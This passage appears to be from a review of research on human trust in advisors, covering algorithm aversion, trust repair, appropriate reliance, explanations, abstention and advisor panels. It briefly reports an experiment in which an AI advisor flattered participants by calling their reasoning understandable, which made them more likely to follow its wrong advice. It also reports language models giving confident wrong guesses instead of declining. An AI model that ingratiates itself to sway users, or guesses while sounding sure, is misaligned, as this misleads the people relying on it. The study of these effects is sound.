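| Reasons only | Stay home and prepare | Lasting friendship means not overextending herself | 40% |

Participants most often chose the advisor that used their own values to argue for the other option. Perhaps they wanted a challenge they could take seriously. But the researchers inferred the "matching" decision from the questionnaire and never asked participants what they would do. Someone who ranks care for friends first may still think she should stay home and prepare, in which case the advisor that supposedly disagreed with her agreed. The result may therefore partly reflect a preference for advisors who agree.

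Participants then considered using the same advisors for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job applicants. The earlier favourite lost its lead, and no advisor was clearly ahead. The gap between the earlier favourite and the advisor that matched on both counts shifted by about 13 percentage points towards the latter. Participants now wanted none of the advisors in 12% of choices when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for review, and 38% when it would act for them. The 12% and 38% figures concern the same six tasks, so a difference in tasks can't explain the gap between them.

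Someone who only asks for advice still makes the decision, so a recommendation she dislikes does her little harm. People may therefore listen to an advisor because it shares their values, but need more than that before they let it act for them. All three advisors were AIs, so the experiment can't show whether shared values matter more or less with a human advisor.

### The expectation that machines don't err

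Researchers who study automation use the term "perfect automation schema" for the expectation that machines, unlike people, perform without error. On this account, people think of machines as rigid and consistent, and of other people as adaptable but prone to slips. If so, they should trust a machine more than a person at first, but lose trust in the machine faster after it makes a mistake.

Prahl explains the second prediction with expectancy violations theory, which holds that behaviour affects our opinion of someone more when it departs from what we expected. People expect colleagues to make mistakes, but are surprised when a machine does. Leffrang and colleagues add the psychologist Hillel Einhorn's distinction between the view that every outcome has a cause that a good enough method would find and the view that some error is unavoidable. People who associate algorithms with the first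 view will treat any error as a defect.

In their review, Baines and colleagues conclude that past mistakes tend to count more heavily against AI advisors than against human ones. Experiments that compare the two directly have produced more mixed results.

### A model's errors and one's own

The best-known evidence comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, 361 people predicted how successful MBA students had been, as a percentile of their class, from information such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, participants had one of four experiences:

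1. They saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each followed by the true result.
2. They made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the true results.
3. They did both.
4. They did neither.

Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. Seeing their own errors didn't make people significantly less likely to choose themselves. Two further studies, with 1,446 people in all, used a task in which participants' average error was nearly twice the model's, and again people who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less. (In the smaller of the two, the effect could be due to chance among those who had seen the model win.)

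Participants had some reason to lose confidence in the model. In the first study, its predictions were off by 23 percentiles on average. If students' percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, guessing 50 every time is off by 25 on average, so the model was barely better than a constant guess. Participants had read that thoughtful analysts built the model and that it was sophisticated, and they learned that it was much less accurate than the description suggested.

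But participants' own forecasts missed by 27, which is worse than the constant guess. Their mistake was to lower their opinion of the model without asking whether they could do better. After seeing the model perform, they were about equally confident in its forecasts and their own. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in both sources still chose the human. They also had to rely on the model entirely or not at all, so a small drop in confidence could make them stop using it.

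### When the comparison is with another advisor

These results mix two things, a reaction to the model's errors and an attachment to one's own opinion. Dietvorst and colleagues separated them in their last study, in which 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. As before, those who had seen the model perform chose it less. The table gives average confidence on a five-point scale, pooled from the groups who had and hadn't seen each source's results.

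| Whose forecasts | Results not seen | Results seen |
|---|---|---|
| Model, when the alternative was oneself | 3.10 | 2.56 |
| Oneself | 2.65 | 2.57 |
| Model, when the alternative was another participant | 3.29 | 2.86 |
| Another participant | 3.06 | 2.88 |

People lost very little confidence in themselves after seeing their own results, but they did lose confidence in another participant. Confidence in the model fell more, by about 0.4 points compared with 0.2 for the other participant. By a rough calculation, this difference is probably real, but it is much smaller than the difference between the model and oneself. People's tolerance of their own errors therefore seems to explain much of their apparent intolerance of machines' errors.

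*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) compared forecasting advice from people and from automation. It didn't find that people generally used human advice more, but according to Prahl's dissertation, which includes this experiment, people judged automated advisors more harshly than human ones after bad advice. In *Out With the Humans, in With the Machines?*, Prahl and Van Swol went on to study what happens when a machine replaces a human advisor partway through a series of forecasts. The dissertation reports that this makes the harsher judgement of machines even stronger. Prahl attributes the effect to contrast, since someone who has just worked with a fallible person may be especially aware of expecting better from the machine.

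The three experiments with 823 people tested the schema for AI and found no sign of it. Participants received ten recommendations about loans, simulated X-rays or containers of a reactive mineral. For half of the participants, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong, such as a full loan for someone with no job and heavy debts. At the end, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100.

| Task | Experienced colleague | AI | Conventional program |
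|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 85 | 76 | 78 |
| X-rays | 83 | 66 | 70 |
| Mineral containers | 79 | 67 | 67 |

In the X-ray and mineral tasks, and possibly in the loan task, the error lowered trust, but trust in the machines fell no more than trust in the colleague. People trusted the colleague more even though they had read that every advisor was over 90% reliable. This contradicts the schema's other prediction, that people expect more from machines at first.

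The design may have hidden some of the effect of the error. Three correct recommendations followed the error before anyone rated their trust, which gave trust time to recover. The researchers also left out 77 people who had followed the wrong recommendation exactly, because they couldn't tell whether these people had trusted the advisor too much or hadn't paid attention. If such people were more common among participants with one kind of advisor, leaving them out would distort the comparison.

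Leffrang and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to advice instead of asking about trust. Their 87 participants played the manager of a flood protection organisation and forecast a river's level ten times, with advice from either an "algorithm" or an "expert". The first piece of advice was bad, and following it cost participants 30% of their starting money. The rest was good. Between the first and second rounds, the weight changed by almost the same amount under both labels, but the margin of error was about 0.27, so the study could have missed even a large difference.

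Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, found that people initially trusted an AI advisor more than human experts. Among 189 South Korean investors who read identical recommendations, trust averaged 4.79 out of 7 when the advice came from an AI and 4.44 when it came from certified financial experts. Another 294 imagined three rounds of advice, and two thirds learned in the second round that the recommended fund had lost money. Trust fell, but the study didn't detect a larger drop for the AI than for the experts. Han and Ko describe trust in AI as unusually sensitive to errors, but their comparison with human experts doesn't support that.

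The choice of comparison explains part of the conflict between these studies, since the model looked worst when people compared it with themselves. It can't explain why Prahl and Van Swol's participants judged automation more harshly than a human advisor when participants in the later studies didn't. What people knew about the advisor's record may matter too, because a single error is less surprising to someone who already knows how often to expect one. An advisor that is about 90% reliable should make roughly one mistake in ten recommendations, which is what participants in the loan and X-ray tasks saw. In the flood task, the screen showed the advisor's average error over the last 34 periods next to each forecast.

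### Recovery and repair

By the tenth round of the flood task, the weight participants gave to the algorithm's advice had risen by 0.28 more than the weight given to the expert's, or by 0.32 more after adjusting for participants' initial expectations. Only the second figure is statistically significant at the usual threshold, and both come from comparing just two rounds. Still, the result suggests that a machine's early mistake does no lasting damage if good advice follows.

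Han and Ko tested whether explaining a loss helps restore trust. After the loss, half of the affected participants read an account of its causes, such as a fall in biotech shares, with guidance on spreading risk. By the third round, trust had risen from about 4.5 in both groups at the start to 4.75 among those who read the explanation and 4.73 among those who didn't. Han and Ko report a significant effect of explanations on how trust changed over time. But the groups began and ended at almost the same level, so the difference must lie in the second round. If participants rated their trust in that round before reading the explanation, it can't have caused the difference. If they rated it afterwards, the explanation reduced the drop in trust, but one more round of advice restored trust just as well without it.

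Han and Ko also draw on research into trust between people, which distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity. Explaining the cause is suited to failures of competence. If the valuation program overpriced flats because its sales data were old, the buyer may well use it again once she knows this and the supplier has updated the data. If the estate agent inflated the prices on purpose, learning this will make her trust the program less.

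A developer can correct a fault in an AI system for every user at once, which nobody can do for a mistaken belief shared by a thousand doctors. But users can't easily see whether the correction worked or caused new faults. The updated system is also partly a new advisor, so the old version's record, good or bad, is weaker evidence of its reliability.

### When one error is enough

Whether someone should drop an advisor after one error depends on what the error implies about the next case. Suppose a colleague and a program each get 5% of doses wrong. The colleague makes his mistakes at random, when he is tired or distracted. The program gets the dose wrong for all premature babies, who make up 5% of the patients, and right for everyone else. If each gets a premature baby's dose wrong, the colleague still has a 5% chance of error with the next premature baby, but the program is certain to be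 wrong again.

The clinician should stop following the program's advice on premature babies and keep following it for other patients. At first, though, she won't know whether the fault affects premature babies, all babies or one drug, so it makes sense to be careful with a wider group until she finds out. The contrast between people and machines isn't absolute, since a doctor who learned a wrong rule will repeat it for years, and a language model may answer the same question differently at different times.

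People may also reasonably react more strongly to a machine's error than to a person's if they are less sure how reliable the machine is. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that a new system is sound and errs in 1% of cases, and a 20% chance that it is faulty and errs in 20%. She expects an error rate of 4.8%. After a single error, the chance that the system is faulty rises to 83%, and the error rate she expects rises to about 17%. She expects almost the same initial error rate, about 5%, from a colleague, but she is confident in that figure, so one error from him gives her no reason to change it.

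By the same reasoning, her trust should recover if the system's next recommendations are right. The error rate she expects falls to about 8% after ten in a row and to about 2% after twenty, which is lower than before the error. A sharp loss of trust is therefore reasonable only if she remains open to new evidence, and someone who stops using the system after the first error will never see that evidence.

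She also has to consider what she would use instead. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, the model would have earned participants an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts, so those who abandoned the model after seeing its errors usually chose something worse. When the advice is a number, she can give it less weight without dropping the advisor. Even if one bad estimate convinces her that the advisor is no more accurate than she is, she should still give its advice a weight of 0.5.

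## What it costs when trust does not match reliability

Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. A user who drops a good system after one mistake, for example, will make errors that its advice would have prevented. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, so a user who never doubts the system will repeat every error it makes. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

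These definitions depend on how each case turns out, which the decision-maker doesn't know when she decides. Suppose a clinician follows an alert from a system with an excellent record, and the alert is wrong. By definition she has over-relied on the system, though her decision was sensible. The terms are better for counting errors over many cases than for judging anyone by a single case.

### One hundred yes-or-no cases

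Suppose a clinician has to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a skin lesion needs a biopsy. On her own, she would answer 70 correctly. A decision support system would answer 80 correctly, and its errors are independent of hers.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 56 | 14 |
| Clinician wrong | 24 | 6 |

They disagree in 38 cases. (In the six where both are wrong they give the same answer, so nothing warns her.) If she follows the system in a fixed share t of the conflicts, whatever the case, the number she gets right is

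56 + 24t + 14(1 − t) = 70 + 10t.

She gets 70 right when t is 0 and 80 when t is 1. Her score rises as her trust increases across this range, but it can never exceed the system's own.

If she can't tell one conflict from another, she should follow the system in all of them, because it is right in more than half. Her disagreement is some evidence against the system, which is right in 80% of all cases but in only 24 of the 38 conflicts, or 63%. If she followed it in only 80% of the conflicts, to match its overall reliability, she would be right 78% of the time instead of 80%.

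She can beat the system if she can tell good advice from bad, even imperfectly. Suppose she follows the system in 80% of the conflicts where it is right and in 40% of those where it is wrong. She then gains 19.2 of the 24 cases and keeps 8.4 of the 14, for a total of 83.6 right answers. She has followed the system in about 65% of the conflicts. Following it in a random 65% would give her only 76.5, so about seven of her right answers come from choosing which advice to follow.

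Trust in the system as a whole can determine t, but she can't use it to pick out the cases. To do that, she needs something that differs from case to case, such as knowledge of the subject or of the system's weak spots.

The count gives every error the same weight. If a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, she may do best to order a biopsy whenever either of their answers is yes, even if she then gets fewer answers right.

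### How well people tell good advice from bad

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. Dermatologists had judged skin lesions, for example, and members of the public had tried to spot faked videos or predict whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and in 20% of cases where their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong.

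People could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent. In the 100-case example, these rates would give the clinician 75.4 right answers, which is better than she does alone but worse than the system. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to see what limits her. The theory treats the ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from the general readiness to accept advice. If she kept the modest ability that these rates imply but accepted advice as readily as would be best for her accuracy, she would follow about 93% of the right advice and 85% of the wrong, and get 80.4 answers right. More trust would help people like these a good deal, but it would leave them almost level with the system.

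The main purpose of the analysis was to test a procedure that doesn't ask anyone to judge advice:

1. A person and the AI answer the same question separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with answers that people had given without AI. It beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of cases, while people who received the AI's advice switched to it about half as often. One likely reason is that the tie-breaker has no earlier answer to defend.

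Tie-breakers did worse when the AI was wrong. They rejected its answer in only 47% of those conflicts, while people who received the advice rejected it in 80%. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, tie-breakers would have been right about as often in these cases as in any others. Cases that mislead an AI probably mislead many people too. In the 100-case example, the procedure would score 82.6 with independent errors, but 79.6 with the tie-breakers' actual rates.

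The procedure also needs a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, varying by task, and that person has to be reasonably good at the task. In one dataset, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time, and the AI 87%. Using a tie-breaker who is close to guessing loses much of the AI's accuracy. In that dataset, following the AI more often would have worked at least as well.

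### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists, with 15 years' experience on average, to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". The dermatologists rated each image first without help and then with an AI's rating beside it. The researchers told them that the AI was right 80% of the time and made its rating wrong for five of the 24 images.

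The dermatologists were right in 63.9% of cases before the advice and 64.9% after it. They would have reached 79% by copying the AI. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Under-reliance therefore left 1,245 wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 82 right answers that over-reliance led them to abandon.

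By these figures, the dermatologists followed wrong advice in 14% of conflicts and right advice in 10%, as if they were worse than chance at telling the two apart. This is probably because Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 55 on a malignant lesion therefore went from right to wrong, but one who moved from 35 to 55 was still wrong. Measured by the weight of advice, the dermatologists relied slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice.

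Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI corrected more of their own errors (a correlation of about 0.24) but kept fewer of their correct answers (about −0.21). A higher t has the same effect in the 100-case example. Trust was associated with more reliance on both good and bad advice, and nothing suggests that dermatologists with more trust were better at telling them apart.

The experiment may overstate how easily experts can reject bad advice. The researchers picked the AI's errors without regard to difficulty, so the AI sometimes misjudged lesions that a dermatologist would find easy. A real system's errors may more often involve images that doctors also misjudge.

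### Judges who override

In some US courts, judges see a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, calculates the score from nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on such tools and found that judges often override them. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time. Overly lenient and overly harsh decisions were both about as common as in cases where judges saw no recommendation.

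Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence of over-reliance in this research. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. But frequent overrides amount to under-reliance only if the tool is more accurate than the judges, and that is uncertain. A review of six pretrial tools found that, when comparing a random defendant who will reoffend with one who won't, the tools rate the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. One analysis of the field trial concluded that the recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions, because they were too harsh. If the person is right in 80 cases and the system in 70, the formula becomes 80 − 10t, so any increase in trust leads to fewer correct decisions.

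Some judges seem to know when to override the tool. In a study described in the review, Angelova and colleagues compared 62 judges and found that a minority made better decisions than the tool. These judges considered relevant facts beyond the score, and were less likely to release defendants when the case had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. Judges whose overrides made matters worse also looked beyond the score, but they were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

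Nobody can count these errors exactly, because a court finds out whether a released defendant reoffends but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge who wrongly jails people therefore gets no feedback on those mistakes, and neither does a tool that recommends jailing them.

### When a language model guesses

Judges and dermatologists can form their own opinion before seeing advice, but someone who asks a language model a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so she has nothing to compare the model's answer with. It would help her to know how likely that answer is to be correct.

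*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The rate can differ greatly even between models from the same company. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it fell from 92% to 51% between two successive OpenAI models at their highest setting. A user's experience with one version is therefore a poor guide to the next.

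Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one guesses 92% of the time and gives about 28 wrong answers, so 72% of its answers are right. The other guesses 51% of the time and gives about 15 wrong answers, so 82% of its answers are right. An answer from the second model deserves more trust, even though both models get the same number of questions right. These tests use hard questions, and models may guess less often on everyday ones.

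A reader can't tell from a single answer whether a model guesses or declines to answer when it lacks the information. A guess can sound as confident as a fact, so tone is a poor cue, though people tend to take confidence for accuracy. How often the model declines to answer is a better cue, but the reader can only learn this over many questions. If it has never declined, she has reason to doubt the answers she can't check.

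People also respond to cues that have nothing to do with knowledge. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) had 462 working adults judge which of two populations was larger, in six rounds. The AI always recommended the option the participant had not chosen, so it was right exactly when the participant was wrong. For some participants, it first acknowledged their reasoning and called their answer understandable. This raised the odds that they would switch to wrong advice by about 50% and to right advice by about 80%, though the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. If 30% of people would otherwise have switched, 39% would now switch to wrong advice and 44% to right advice. The AI had more influence when it seemed to understand people, but there is no reliable evidence that this made them better at choosing when to follow it.

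### Explanations

Developers often add explanations to recommendations so that users can spot the poorly reasoned ones. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars cost more than $15,000, with help from an AI. The AI was right 98% of the time in testing, so the researchers tampered with some of its inputs to produce clear mistakes. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had raised or lowered the AI's estimate.

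The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Other things being equal, people who found it more transparent adopted fewer wrong recommendations. But they also thought the AI was more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with those beliefs adopted more wrong recommendations. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects for correct recommendations.

Only the explanations were randomly assigned in this experiment. Participants reported their trust and their views on responsibility after the task, so their answers may partly reflect how often they had followed the AI. The safest conclusion is that explanations can raise trust without making it more accurate.

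A larger body of data is consistent with this. Four of Berger and colleagues' datasets included 16 versions of explanations and covered more than 50,000 decisions. Overall, explanations did not clearly change how well people told right advice from wrong or how readily they accepted advice. Among dermatologists, advice with an explanation did no better than advice without one.

Evidence that people can check may be more useful than an explanation of how the AI reached its answer. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, participants could open the documents behind each verdict, and they used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. A list of the features that raised a car's price doesn't let people check the answer in this way.

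### Advice that is sometimes withheld

A system could also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how users react to this. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose, and could revise each one after seeing an AI's response. For some participants, the AI twice displayed "No advice available". The researchers then measured how often each group accepted the AI's advice on the last two decisions.

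Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance of the AI's advice was 53.3% if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38.2% if it had always given it. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts who always received advice had come to accept it less often. Sometimes withholding advice seems to have prevented this decline, but it did not make self-rated experts more willing to accept the AI's advice than before.

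Wolczynski and colleagues think that weighing up advice tires people who have confident opinions of their own. These participants reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Alternatively, people may have tired of pointless disagreement, because the AI that always gave advice on two turns recommended an option that was different from theirs but equally good. However, participants who met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later.

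The silences changed how much the self-rated experts relied on the AI, with no detectable change in their confidence in its recommendations. The experiment can't show whether reliance became more accurate. The silences carried no information because the researchers chose them at random. The advice was also always sound, so accepting more of it could only help.

A real system would withhold the advice in which it had the lowest confidence. Suppose that, in the 100-case example, it withholds advice in 20 cases and would have been wrong in 10 of them. The clinician gets 14 of those 20 right by herself. If she follows every recommendation in the other 80, she gets 70 of them right, for a total of 84. That is four more than the system would get alone, and she does not have to tell good advice from bad. If the system had withheld advice in 20 cases at random, she would have got only 78 right. Withholding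 advice improves results when the system would be less accurate than the user in the cases where it gives none.

### Several advisors at once

Patients can get a second opinion from another doctor, and users can now easily consult several AI systems. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran experiments with 348 people using panels of one, three or five AI advisors, each of which was right in exactly 35 of 50 cases. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. With three advisors instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on incomes, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on dates. Accuracy on reoffending did not reliably improve, and five advisors were not reliably better than one on any task.

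The table shows how often participants gave up their own answer when it conflicted with the majority of a three-member panel.

| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Split | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Split | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
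| Dating | Split | 37% | 35% |

People were far more willing to switch when the panel was unanimous, whether it was right or wrong. Among panels with the same level of agreement, they could hardly tell right advice from wrong. In the reoffending and dating tasks, they followed unanimous panels at least as often when the panels were wrong as when they were right, though each person saw few such cases and the figures are rough.

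Following a unanimous panel can still be sensible. If three advisors are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, they are right 93% of the time when all three agree, but a majority of two is right only 70% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisors had all learned from the same 500 examples, however, so their agreement was weaker evidence than this. When participants had disagreed with the panel on the income task, their final answers were right 57% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 51% if it was split. The differences on the other two tasks could be due to chance. The panels of three thus made reliance a little more accurate, but unanimity mostly changed how much people relied on them.

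A second opinion that often contradicts the first can have the opposite effect. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether film reviews were positive, with advice from an AI. Adding a second opinion to every case in effect lowered t. It reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, and accuracy didn't change significantly. It made no difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI.

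Lu and colleagues then let people request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once over-relied on the AI less without rejecting more good advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for a second opinion may recognise some of the cases where they need one. They may also be more careful to begin with, a possibility the researchers could only partly rule out by comparing them with similar participants.

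### Mistakes that reach every user

Human advisors mislead people too. The physicians in Gaube and colleagues' experiment often accepted wrong diagnoses, whether these were labeled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. The calculation for the 100 cases is also the same if the advisor is a colleague who is right in 80 of them.

When many people take advice from the same system, its errors can mislead all of them at once. Suppose that 100 clinicians see the same kind of difficult case, and each asks a different colleague who is right 80% of the time. If the colleagues' errors are independent, about 20 clinicians will receive wrong advice. If all 100 instead ask one system that is also right 80% of the time and gives everyone the same answer, there is a 20% chance that all of them will receive wrong advice and an 80% chance that none will. The average number of errors is the same in both cases.

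Clinicians who follow the same system also lose the chance to catch its errors by comparing their answers. If each source of advice is right 80% of the time, three clinicians who consult different colleagues and go with the majority will be right about 90% of the time, as long as the colleagues' errors are independent. In practice the gain is smaller, because colleagues who trained together share errors. Three clinicians who follow one system will always agree and will be right 80% of the time, and their agreement may make them more confident in a wrong answer.

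Berger and colleagues raise the possibility that people who rely on AI may gradually lose their own skills. If the clinician's own score falls from 70 to 60 and she still follows 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, her total drops from 83.6 to 80.8. She would probably also get worse at telling right advice from wrong, since she would know less about the cases. She could still ask a colleague who has kept those skills, but there may be none left if everyone in the clinic has relied on the same system for years.
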